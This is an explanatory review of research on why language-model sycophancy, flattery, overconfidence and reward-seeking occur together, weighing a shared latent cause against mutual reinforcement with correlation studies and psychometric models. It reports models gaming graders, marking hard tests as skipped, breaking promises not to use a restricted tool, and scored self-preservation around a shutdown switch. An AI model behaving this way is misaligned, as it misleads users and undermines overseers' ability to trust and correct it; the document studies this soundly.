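# Shared cause or mutual reinforcement: why undesired language-model behaviours occur together

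## The behaviours and the two explanations

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting each word or word fragment from all the text before it. Companies train them to act as conversational assistants, and these assistants share several faults. They agree with users who are wrong, praise users too much and express more certainty than their accuracy warrants. Some also aim for a high score from whatever is grading them, even when a worse answer scores higher.

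There are two main explanations for why these behaviours often occur together. The first is a shared latent cause, a single variable inside the model that produces all of them. The usual candidate is a persona, a character that the model represents internally and that shapes its behaviour across many topics. The second is mutual reinforcement, in which each behaviour makes the others more likely, within a conversation, through users' reactions or through later training. Developers could weaken every behaviour at once by suppressing a shared cause, but to stop mutual reinforcement they would have to find and disrupt an interaction that sustains it.

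### One conversation, four behaviours

An invented conversation contains all four behaviours. A user tells a chatbot about a plan to put 40,000 dollars of savings into a houseplant subscription business. Each box will sell for 25 dollars and cost 30 dollars to pack and ship. The user expects a profit within six months and asks for an opinion. The model replies that the user has a rare gift for business, agrees that the profit will come within six months and puts the probability at 95%. This kind of warm reply tends to earn a high rating. But the company would lose five dollars on every box, so its losses would grow with sales. When someone else asks the same model, in neutral terms, whether a firm can profit by selling a product for 25 dollars when it costs 30 dollars to supply, the model correctly answers no.

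Sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy. The form most often measured is sycophantic agreement, which here means endorsing the six-month profit. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, define it by comparing the user's claim, the model's answer and the correct answer. A model that repeats a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5 shows sycophantic agreement, whereas one that repeats a user's correct answer of 6 shows genuine agreement. They count only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, because otherwise it may repeat an error out of ignorance. In the houseplant case, the neutral question about selling at a loss checks whether the model knows the correct answer.

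Other researchers apply pressure in different ways. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found five common methods:

- giving the user a persona and checking whether the answers shift to suit it;
- asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer;
- planting misleading keywords in the question;
- pairing an image with a false statement about it;
- having a second language model judge the replies.

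Each way of measuring sycophancy has weaknesses. A model that drops a correct answer after "Are you sure?" may be changing its answer to suit the user, or it may just be unstable under any follow-up question. None of the reviewed studies measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

Flattery is exaggerated praise of the user, here the "rare gift for business". Some papers call it sycophantic praise and treat it as a kind of sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured it in the replies using a small language model trained to recognise such praise. They counted the praise whether or not the user's claim was correct, so a reply can count as flattery even if it contradicts the user.

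The label "sycophancy" can hide this difference. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, of which 44 covered open agreement with a user's checkable error and 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. They also point to two benchmarks that rank the same models in opposite order. SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT, which tests validation and framing in personal advice, ranks it as the least. Researchers who report that sycophancy occurs with another behaviour therefore need to say which kind they measured.

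Overconfidence means expressing more certainty than accuracy warrants, and here it concerns the stated 95%. Under the standard definition in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026), a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it expresses 80% confidence. One wrong answer at 95% is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated model would get one such answer in twenty wrong. Researchers therefore average over many questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Its calibration gap is the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers. A model that averages 95% confidence and gets 70% right has a gap of +25 points, which is overconfidence. A negative gap is underconfidence.

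Two other common scores lose this sign:

- **Brier score:** the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The houseplant forecast would contribute 0.95², or about 0.90. Guessing at random among four options, and stating 25% each time, gives 0.1875 on average.
- **Expected calibration error:** sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those distances, weighting each group by its size.

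Underconfidence can also raise a model's calibration error, so a higher error after a change in training does not by itself show that the model has become overconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four of their question types, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-recall questions.

Measured confidence can also vary widely depending on how researchers obtain it. They can ask the model for a number or, as Sahoo did, read off the probability it assigns internally to each answer option. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the tested models' stated confidence on a hard ten-option exam was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their answer probabilities.

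The definitions overlap in places. One item in an expert survey by Ye and colleagues describes a model whose expressed confidence mirrors the user's certainty regardless of the evidence. When the user is too sure, this behaviour is both sycophancy and overconfidence. If a study counts it as both, the two will be correlated partly by definition.

### Training and reward-seeking

The fourth behaviour depends on how developers train models. A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as examples of helpful answers. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds, so its effects carry over to every later conversation.

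In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that preference data can give supportive or confident answers too much weight relative to accurate ones. If raters liked encouraging replies to would-be founders, such training would produce the houseplant answer.

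Reinforcement learning is the broader method. The model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader may be a reward model or an automatic check, such as running a program's tests.

Reward-seeking means doing what the model expects its grader to reward, whether or not users or developers want it. It is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer intends, because a model pursuing the grader's approval then behaves the same as one pursuing the developer's intention. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the preferences are swapped. If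 both copies follow the grader, the model is reward-seeking, and the difference between their behaviour measures how strongly it seeks reward.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. A late version broke this promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

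Reward hacking, by contrast, means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task's designers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a model that habitually marks difficult software tests as "skip". This is reward hacking, but it may be a narrow habit that involves no representation of a grader.

The houseplant reply is ambiguous for the same reason. The model may have tailored it to an expected grader, or training may have given the model a simple habit of encouraging people. One could test this by teaching one copy of the model that graders prefer encouragement and users prefer blunt criticism, teaching another copy the opposite, and comparing their replies. The answer may also depend on the setting. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction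 in ordinary chat, but reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning.

### Activations, directions and steering

Testing for a hidden cause requires looking inside the model at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Each layer produces a long list of them, and unlike the weights, they change with every word.

A direction is a particular pattern of change across such a list. To find one for flattery, researchers take the average activations over many flattering replies and subtract the average over many replies without flattery. A new reply whose activations lie far along this direction probably contains flattery. A persona direction tracks a persona or trait in the same way, and researchers call it a persona vector when they extract it by contrasting replies with and without the trait.

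The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models (2026)* reports a similarity below 0.04 between the direction that tracks whether a model's answer is accurate and the direction that tracks the model's stated confidence. A model can therefore contain usable information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect.

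Steering changes the model's activations while it is writing, from h to h + αv, where h is the list of activations, v is a direction and α is the strength. A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less. If adding a direction makes the model flatter more, the direction has some causal influence on flattery and is not merely correlated with it.

### Two causal diagrams

The two explanations originate in a dispute in psychology over whether the symptoms of a mental disorder come from a shared underlying disease or cause one another. Borsboom (2017), in *A network theory of mental disorders*, illustrates the first view with a lung tumour that causes chest pain and breathlessness, where removing the tumour relieves both. He illustrates the second with a delusion that makes a person suspicious, which leads to isolation, which keeps the delusion from being corrected. In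 a diagram of either explanation, an arrow from one item to another means that intervening to change the first would change the probability of the second.

In the diagram for a shared latent cause, one hidden variable has an arrow to each of the four behaviours, and no arrows connect the behaviours to each other. Under this explanation, the user's excited opening message in the houseplant conversation activates an eager-to-please persona, which produces the compliment, the endorsement, the 95% and the pull towards a high rating. The compliment doesn't contribute to the endorsement. If an experimenter deleted the compliment from the reply and let the model continue from there, the model would endorse the plan just as often, because the persona would still be active.

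The diagram for mutual reinforcement has no hidden variable, and arrows run in both directions between the behaviours. The model opens with a compliment, perhaps only because many friendly replies do. The compliment is now part of the text from which the model predicts its next words, and a warning that the business cannot work would fit badly after praise for the user's business sense. The model therefore endorses the plan, then gives it a high probability of success, since a low figure would undercut the endorsement. The user replies with thanks and a bigger plan, which is a further cue that approval counts most here, and the model's next reply is even more flattering. Deleting the first compliment would make everything after it less likely.

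Such a loop can show hysteresis, meaning that a state persists after its trigger has gone. The user may calm down and ask for a sober review of the costs, but the model may keep endorsing the plan because its earlier endorsements remain in the conversation. A persona that stays active would look much the same, so persistence alone does not show which explanation is correct. The two explanations can also be combined, since a persona might start the behaviours and a loop might then keep them going.

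### Four senses of "occur together"

Studies that report these behaviours occurring together often compare quite different things.

| Level | What researchers compare | In the houseplant case |
|---|---|---|
| Across models | Average scores of many different models | The models that endorse the most bad plans also flatter the most |
| Across fine-tuned versions | Copies of one model after different fine-tuning | Training a model to endorse bad plans also makes it flatter more |
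| Across answers | Many separate replies from one unchanged model | The replies that endorse a bad plan are usually the ones that contain praise |
| Across turns | Successive replies in one conversation | Praise in one reply precedes a firmer endorsement in the next |

A pattern at one level may be absent or even reversed at another. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give the example of speed and accuracy. People who answer test questions quickly also tend to answer them accurately, but any one person makes more mistakes when hurrying. The levels can also agree, but showing this requires evidence from both. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* points out that taller people are usually heavier and that a growing child also gains weight.

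ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the larger model of a generation had the better Brier score in every family they tested. If larger models also flattered less, flattery and poor calibration would be correlated across models, with size as the common cause. But a model's size is the same for every answer it writes, so size could not explain why one answer flatters and the next does not. Preference training could also produce a misleading correlation. If one company's raters liked praise, agreement and certainty, its model might acquire three separate habits. Those habits would distinguish it from other companies' models even if no variable inside the model connected them.

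Even a very tidy pattern across models would not establish how the behaviours are related within each model. Kievit and colleagues describe simulations in which every person varied over time along two, three or four separate dimensions, yet a single factor adequately described the differences between people. One general factor across models is therefore compatible with several independent mechanisms inside each. A comparison of models' averages might also miss a loop of mutual reinforcement if it ran equally strongly in every model.

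Ye and colleagues cite data from Anthropic showing a sycophancy rate of 18% in Claude's conversations that included pushback from the user, against 9% in those without. These figures compare different conversations, so they don't establish that pushback makes the model more sycophantic in later turns. Some topics may attract both stubborn users and sycophantic answers. To separate the two possibilities, a researcher would have to add pushback to one of two copies of the same conversation and compare the replies that follow.

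## How strongly the behaviours are correlated

Three studies from 2026 each measured many undesired behaviours and how strongly they were correlated. The correlation is strong across models from many companies, weak across OpenAI's models and very strong across fine-tuned copies. None measured all four of sycophancy, flattery, overconfidence and reward-seeking. Part of the correlation comes from how the researchers chose and scored their models.

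### Models from nine companies

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine companies, from small open models such as Qwen3 14B to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Their 904 scenarios cover 37 behaviours. In one sycophancy scenario, the user wants help polishing the pitch for a wellness subscription that loses 90 dollars on every customer. If the model points this out, the user answers that WeWork and Uber lost money too, and then claims to have raised two million dollars for an earlier company. A model does well if it stands by its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 also acted as the judge and scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with 5 the best score for every behaviour.

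The average correlation between pairs of behaviours was 0.54, on a scale where 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they have no linear relation. About 95% of the correlations were positive. A model that is rarely sycophantic therefore usually does well on the other tests too.

Petrova and Burden summarised these correlations with principal component analysis. Each model has 37 scores, one per behaviour. They rescaled each behaviour's scores to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 37. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible and is uncorrelated with those before it. The first component had a variance of 22.28, or 60.2% of the total, and the second accounted for 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component's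 variance would exceed 5.34, or about 14% of the total, only one time in twenty. One number per model can therefore summarise all 37 scores fairly well, and Petrova and Burden call it a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests.

A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the first component. Sycophancy has a loading of 0.885 and reward hacking has one of 0.859. If the two behaviours shared only this component, their scores would correlate at about 0.885 × 0.859, or 0.76.

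The exception is self-preservation, with a loading of −0.113. Under Petrova and Burden's scoring rules, a reply gets a 5 if it supports keeping a switch that can shut the model down, so the negative loading means that models with better scores on the other behaviours did slightly worse on this one. Petrova and Burden interpret it the opposite way, as better-behaved models showing less self-preservation. With only 24 models, −0.113 is also statistically indistinguishable from zero, so self-preservation may be unrelated to the other behaviours.

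### OpenAI's own models

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found a much weaker pattern. They compared 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations of sycophancy, deception, reward hacking, factual accuracy and other behaviours. Some evaluations were public benchmarks by outside researchers, and others were OpenAI's own. The rank correlation between pairs of evaluations, which compares only the order in which they place the models, averaged 0.107.

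Chance alone would produce an average correlation between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of cases, based on 10,000 shuffles of each test's scores among the models. The observed average is clearly above this range but still small. On average, a model's rank on one test is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

The first principal component accounted for 28.2% of the variance, against 15.3% to 20.8% in the shuffled data. This share looks large beside an average correlation of 0.107. If all 33 tests correlated equally at that level, the first component would account for only about 13%:

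(1 + 32 × 0.107) / 33 ≈ 0.13

The difference arises because a component can have negative weights. When models improve on one group of tests while getting worse on another, this adds to the component but lowers the average correlation. Clusters of closely related tests also add to the component, as do chance patterns in a sample of only 13 models.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested the component's predictions by leaving out one test at a time, calculating the component from the other 32 and using it to predict how the models would rank on the missing test. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.288 on average, where chance would give between about −0.1 and 0.1. The common pattern is therefore real in this set of models, though weak.

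Tests of the same behaviour did not always correlate strongly. Two sycophancy tests did, one written by Anthropic's models and one internal to OpenAI, as did two tests of whether a model recognises that it lacks the information to answer. But EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both test reward hacking, did not. If two tests of reward hacking rank models differently, a weak correlation between reward hacking and sycophancy may partly reflect the choice of test.

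### Fine-tuned copies

The strongest correlation comes from models that researchers deliberately made worse. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for it, EMERGE, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and incorrect financial advice, producing 104 fine-tuned models. They then measured eight behaviours: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, discrimination, abusive content, dangerous content, hostility to humans, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

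For each behaviour they calculated how far the fine-tuning had moved the model towards the worst possible rate:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that goes from 20% sycophantic answers to 60% has a shift of 0.5, because it rose by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8. The researchers left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, so if a model was trained on bad medical advice, giving more of that advice did not count towards its shift. They also trained control copies on harmless answers, nearly always to the same questions. The average shift was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the controls, so the content of the answers caused most of the change.

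Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average shift before looking for components, so that differences between datasets wouldn't create correlations. The first component then accounted for 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours had positive weights on it. They also report an effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent dimensions the behaviours vary along, of 1.63, compared with 7.38 for shuffled data. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the components' squared shares of the variance, so eight equal components would give 8 and a single component with all the variance would give 1. Here the first component contributes 0.775², or 0.60, to the sum and the others together add about 0.01, which gives 1 / 0.61, or roughly 1.6.

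Fine-tuned copies of language models with the same overall level of misalignment often misbehave in different ways. Most studies of emergent misalignment report only one rate, the share of answers to eight open-ended questions that a judge considers misaligned. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned copies with identical rates. For the behaviour on which each pair differed most, the median difference in shift was 0.28, four times what they would expect from the choice of test questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Behaviour can also change when the rate is zero. Copies trained on wrong mathematics averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, but their deception shifted by 0.31.

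The single rate explained 76% to 79% of the variation in abusive content, hallucination and hostility to humans, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. Deception dominated the second component, which accounted for another 9.8% of the variance. The two results are compatible because the first component mostly captures how much a copy has changed, and copies that have changed equally can still differ in which behaviours changed. Pairs with equal rates can also come from different datasets, and the component analysis had removed differences between datasets.

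### General capability

A more capable model may do better on many alignment tests simply because it understands them better. For example, a model needs to do some arithmetic to notice that a subscription loses 90 dollars on each customer. Petrova and Burden compared their general factor with a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, which covered 19 of their 24 models. The correlation was 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52% of the variation in the factor.

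Holding capability constant weakens the link between sycophancy and reward hacking less than that figure might suggest. If the two behaviours are related only through the general factor, and capability affects them only through that factor, their correlation would fall from about 0.76 to about 0.60. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that capability cannot explain the whole relationship in these data.

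To control for capability directly, Jagadeesh and colleagues averaged each model's results on science, mathematics and programming tests, then subtracted the part of every alignment score that this average predicted. The mean correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063, which was still above chance. The first component's share of the variance hardly changed, at 28.8%, and a test of harmful sycophancy still loaded on it.

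Fine-tuning could make a model fail many tests at once by damaging its abilities, but changes in capability correlated only weakly with shifts in hallucination (−0.27) and hardly at all with shifts in sycophancy (−0.07). Lost ability is therefore a poor explanation of the sycophancy results, although it may have contributed in Ministral-3-14B, which changed most and lost almost seven percentage points on the capability tests.

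Companies also differ in a way that adjusting for capability does not account for. In Petrova and Burden's data, models available only through their developers averaged 4.05, while models with downloadable weights averaged 3.41. A company that spends heavily on alignment training probably works on sycophancy, deception and reward hacking together. Its models would then do well on all three even if each improvement required separate work, a possibility Petrova and Burden acknowledge.

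### Scores from a single judge

If one judge scores several behaviours, its impression of one may affect its scores for the others. This halo effect would create a correlation even between unrelated behaviours. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) collected 8,830 responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini to prompts that invited flattery, agreement with errors or help with unethical acts. A Gemini model scored each response for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal in a single pass. Responses with worse sycophancy scores also had worse truthfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.40. Keough notes that a halo effect could have produced this, because the judge gave both scores together and nobody checked the facts independently. The correlation also depends on a small minority of responses, since 94% had the best possible truthfulness score.

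Human raters and the AI judge disagreed about how closely refusing a request was related to not flattering the user. When five people scored 73 of the responses, the correlation between the two qualities was 0.71. The AI judge's scores for the same responses gave a correlation of 0.07. Because the responses were identical, the gap must come from the scoring. The human figure may not hold for people in general, since the raters included Keough and three members of Keough's family. On a larger sample, three other AI judges, one of them also a Gemini model, gave correlations between 0.23 and 0.41.

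The three larger studies are less exposed to this problem. Petrova and Burden used Claude as their main judge, but it scored each behaviour on separate conversations, so its impression of one answer could not affect another behaviour's score. Claude might still have favoured the general style of some models and given them better scores on every behaviour. Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescore about 450 conversations, and their scores correlated with Claude's at 0.77 and 0.72. After adjusting for how strict each judge was, Petrova and Burden found almost no favouritism by Claude towards other Claude models. All three judges could still share a preference. Claude also agreed with human raters much more closely on the scores than on which faults were present, as one would expect if the scores partly reflected a general impression.

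Domingues and colleagues used separate questions and scoring instructions for each behaviour, and two judges from different companies ranked the eight models identically. Jagadeesh and colleagues used tests from many different researchers, with different graders. Their study is therefore the best protected against correlations caused by a common judge, and it found the weakest correlations. However, it also tested different models from the other studies, so the comparison cannot show how much the judge matters.

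### Models that barely change

The 77.5% figure has a different problem, which is that fine-tuning may change some models more than others. Even if it changed sycophancy and hallucination through two separate mechanisms, both behaviours would shift a lot in the models that change easily and very little in the rest. This difference between models would be enough to make the two behaviours strongly correlated across the copies.

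The eight models differ greatly in their average shift, which was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The order of the models was similar across datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between them. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before their analysis but not each model's, so the differences between models remain in the first component.

They attribute Qwen3.8-27B's eight near-zero shifts to the way they fine-tuned it. They added small trainable parts to each model, and in this one the parts reached the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier words, in only 16 of 64 layers. Even after training on hallucinated answers, the model did not hallucinate more. If this explanation is right, the shifts are near zero because the training had little effect, and they are not evidence of how the behaviours are related.

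In the published averages, shifts in sycophancy and deception correlate at 0.45 across all eight models, and at −0.52 without the two extreme models, Ministral-3-14B and Qwen3.8-27B. Six models are too few to show that the two behaviours really move in opposite directions, but the positive correlation clearly depends on the two extremes. The correlation between sycophancy and hallucination falls less when the same two models are removed, from 0.89 to 0.56. A fairer test would also subtract each model's average, then check whether a dataset that makes a model unusually sycophantic also makes it unusually deceptive.

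### Why the studies disagree

The percentages are hard to compare because the studies measured different numbers of behaviours. In a very large sample, each component would account for about 12.5% of the variance if there were eight unrelated behaviours, but less than 3% if there were 37. Average correlations are easier to compare. A first component that accounts for 77.5% of the variance among eight behaviours implies an average correlation of at most 0.74, compared with 0.54 across the nine companies' models and 0.107 across OpenAI's.

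Much of the gap between 0.54 and 0.107 could come from the choice of models. Petrova and Burden's models differ widely in size, ability and safety training, while OpenAI's come from one company and probably had similar training. If each test score is the sum of a common part, with variance V across models, and an independent part, with variance N, the correlation between two tests is V / (V + N). A correlation of 0.54 requires V to be about 1.17 times N, and a correlation of 0.107 requires it to be about 0.12 times N. For the same N, the standard deviation of the common part would need to be only about a third as large among OpenAI's models. The correlation could therefore fall this far even if the behaviours were related in the same way in both sets of models.

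The studies also used different tests. Petrova and Burden's scenarios all have a similar format and were scored by the same judge, which tends to raise correlations. Jagadeesh and colleagues combined text adventures, programming tasks, multiple-choice questions and ordinary conversations. A model's skill at one format may affect only its scores in that format, which tends to lower correlations.

EMERGE compares changes in behaviour after harmful fine-tuning, whereas the other two compare finished models. Its high figure shows that such training often worsens many behaviours together, but the behaviours may not be as closely linked in models that companies release.

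### Which of the four behaviours they measured

The studies cover the four behaviours unevenly.

| Study | Sycophancy | Flattery | Overconfidence | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | Yes | Not separately | No test of calibration | Reward hacking only |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Yes, at least two tests | No separate test named | Indirectly, through declining to answer | Reward hacking only |
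| Domingues and colleagues | Yes, three kinds | No | No | No |

Some studies include flattery but do not score it separately. In one of Petrova and Burden's sycophancy scenarios, a user with depression wants to quit a stable job to trade shares and begs for encouragement. A model that fails may be endorsing a bad plan, praising the user or both, and the single score does not show which. Keough's prompts include direct demands for praise, which drew the most sycophantic responses of any category, but the judge scored flattery and agreement on the same scale.

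The tests largely leave out overconfidence. Declining to answer an unanswerable question is related to it, but a model can decline correctly and still be too sure of the answers it gives. Hallucination is also different, since a model can give a false answer with little confidence. The reward-hacking tests are similarly limited because they do not establish whether a model was trying to satisfy a grader.

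In EMERGE, fine-tuning affected some forms of sycophancy much more than others. It made models more likely to match a user's political views (an average shift of 0.248) and to accept a wrong answer the user suggested (0.125), but it barely changed how often they abandoned a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" (0.005).

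## Why correlations alone cannot decide

Even if researchers knew exactly how strongly sycophancy, reward hacking and other undesired behaviours are correlated, they could not tell from the correlations whether the behaviours share a cause or reinforce one another. Psychologists have met the same problem in studying intelligence and mental disorders. Their mathematics shows why correlations leave the question open and suggests tests that could answer it.

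### General intelligence

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. He later proposed that a single general intelligence contributes to every score. This idea dominated the field for almost a century, according to *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022).

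Its simplest form is the one-factor model, which Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, write as:

X_i = λ_i η + e_i

X_i is a person's score on test i, and η is the latent variable, here general intelligence. The loading λ_i is how much the score rises when η rises by one unit, and e_i is everything else that affects the score, including luck. The model assumes that the e terms are unrelated to η and to each other, so two scores are correlated only because both depend on η. If η has a variance of 1, the covariance of tests i and j is λ_i λ_j.

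In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed the mutualism model, which has no general intelligence. Instead, abilities help one another to grow. Language helps a child to think, for example, and thinking helps the child to learn language. The equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give it as:

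dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_{j≠i} M_ij x_i x_j / K_i

- x_i is the level of ability i, and dx_i/dt is its rate of growth at a given moment.
- a_i sets how quickly the ability grows.
- K_i is the level it would reach without help, which depends on the person's genes and environment.
- M_ij is how strongly ability j helps ability i.
- Σ_{j≠i} adds up the help from all the other abilities.

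The first term describes growth that slows down as the ability approaches K_i. The second term adds the growth that comes from the other abilities. Growth stops when the two terms sum to zero, which happens at:

x_i = K_i + Σ_{j≠i} M_ij x_j

Suppose there are three abilities and every M_ij is 0.2. Two people have the same limits K, except that the first person's limit for vocabulary is one point higher. Solving the three equations shows that the first person's vocabulary is 1.11 points higher and each of the other two abilities is 0.28 points higher. If the three limits vary independently and by equal amounts from person to person, each pair of abilities correlates at exactly 0.5, even though no single variable influences all three directly.

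Van der Maas and colleagues had proved, more generally, that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same covariances. A factor found in test scores could therefore be like temperature, which causes the readings on a set of thermometers, or like an economic index, which summarises many companies' results without causing them.

Both theories have critics. Van der Maas and colleagues object that a century of research has produced no agreement on what general intelligence is. Gilles Gignac has argued that if mutualism were true, abilities would become more strongly correlated during childhood, but the general factor is already stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan reply that Gignac's main premise is wrong.

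### Mental disorders

The same problem arises for mental disorders. In 2008, Borsboom first proposed that symptoms cause one another, as an alternative to explaining them by a hidden disease. Supporters of this theory often justify the causal links, such as the one from insomnia to fatigue, by saying that they make sense. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* points out that critics could reject this argument, since intuition is an unreliable guide to causes. The same objection applies to language models. Only an experiment can show that a compliment leads a chatbot to endorse a bad plan, even if the link seems plausible.

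### One set of data, two causal stories

An example with behaviours that are either present or absent shows why correlations cannot decide between a shared cause and mutual reinforcement. Suppose researchers check 16 replies for agreement with an error, flattery and overconfidence. Five replies contain all three behaviours and five contain none. The remaining six each show a different mixture, such as flattery alone. Any two of the behaviours then match in 12 replies and differ in 4, so their correlation is (12 − 4)/16, or 0.5.

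The Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnetism, accounts for these data as a network. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, write it as:

Pr(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ τ_i x_i + Σ_{i<j} ω_ij x_i x_j)

Each x_i is +1 if behaviour i is present and −1 if it is absent. The threshold τ_i is positive if the behaviour tends to be present regardless of the others. The link ω_ij is positive if behaviours i and j tend to match. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With thresholds of zero and links of 0.40, a reply with all three behaviours is about five times as likely as a reply with any particular mixture, and so is a reply with none, as in the 16 replies.

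Kruis and Maris (2016) prove in *Three representations of the Ising model* that a model with a hidden common cause gives exactly the same probabilities. When all the links have the same strength ω, the proof takes three steps.

1. Let s be the sum of the x_i. Because x_i² is always 1, the link terms add up to ωs²/2 minus a constant, and Z absorbs the constant.
2. The mathematician Mark Kac noticed that one can replace the exponential of a square by an integral: exp(a²) = (1/√π) ∫ exp(2aθ − θ²) dθ. Here a is s√(ω/2).
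3. Inside the integral, s is no longer squared, so the expression splits into a separate factor for each behaviour. For any fixed value of θ, the behaviours are therefore independent.

The new variable θ acts as a hidden cause. In the 16-reply example, each behaviour has an 86% chance of appearing when θ is 1 and a 14% chance when θ is −1. Averaging over all values of θ gives the original probabilities of the eight possible patterns. Because the two models give each pattern the same probability, counting patterns cannot distinguish them, however many replies are sampled.

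Kruis and Maris extend the proof to networks with unequal links, although the equivalent model may then need several latent variables. In one of Epskamp and colleagues' examples, three behaviours form a chain, with the first linked to the second and the second to the third. The equivalent model has two latent variables, one that affects all three behaviours and another that pushes the first and third in opposite directions.

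They also prove that selection can produce the same probabilities. Three unrelated behaviours will appear correlated if researchers are more likely to keep the cases in which all three are present or all three are absent. A collection that includes especially good and especially bad conversations but leaves out ordinary ones could have this effect.

A good fit is therefore weak evidence about causes. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (2020) criticises the common practice of treating a factor as a real cause because that one factor fits a set of scores. A network with few links also does not rule out a latent variable, because many methods for estimating networks set weak links to zero by design, as *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data* (2016) notes.

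### Forcing one behaviour down

The two explanations predict different results when someone intervenes. Suppose researchers score many replies for sycophancy, flattery and overconfidence on continuous scales, rescale each behaviour's scores to a standard deviation of 1, and find that every pair of behaviours correlates at 0.5.

In a one-factor model with equal loadings, the correlation is the loading squared, so each loading is √0.5, or 0.71. This model fits perfectly. A network fits equally well, with links given by partial correlations. The partial correlation of two behaviours is the correlation that remains after accounting for the third:

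(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 1/3

The best prediction of any one score is then a third of each of the other two scores added together.

If researchers look for replies in which flattery is one standard deviation below average, both models predict that sycophancy and overconfidence will be half a standard deviation below average. The predictions differ if the researchers lower flattery by one standard deviation, for example by editing the praise out of replies. In the one-factor model, this does not change the latent variable, so sycophancy and overconfidence stay the same.

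In the network, both fall. If the weights of 1/3 are real causal effects, sycophancy and overconfidence each drop by 0.33 at first. Each then pulls the other down further, to −0.44 in the next round and −0.48 in the one after that. They settle at the level x where:

x = −1/3 + x/3, so x = −1/2

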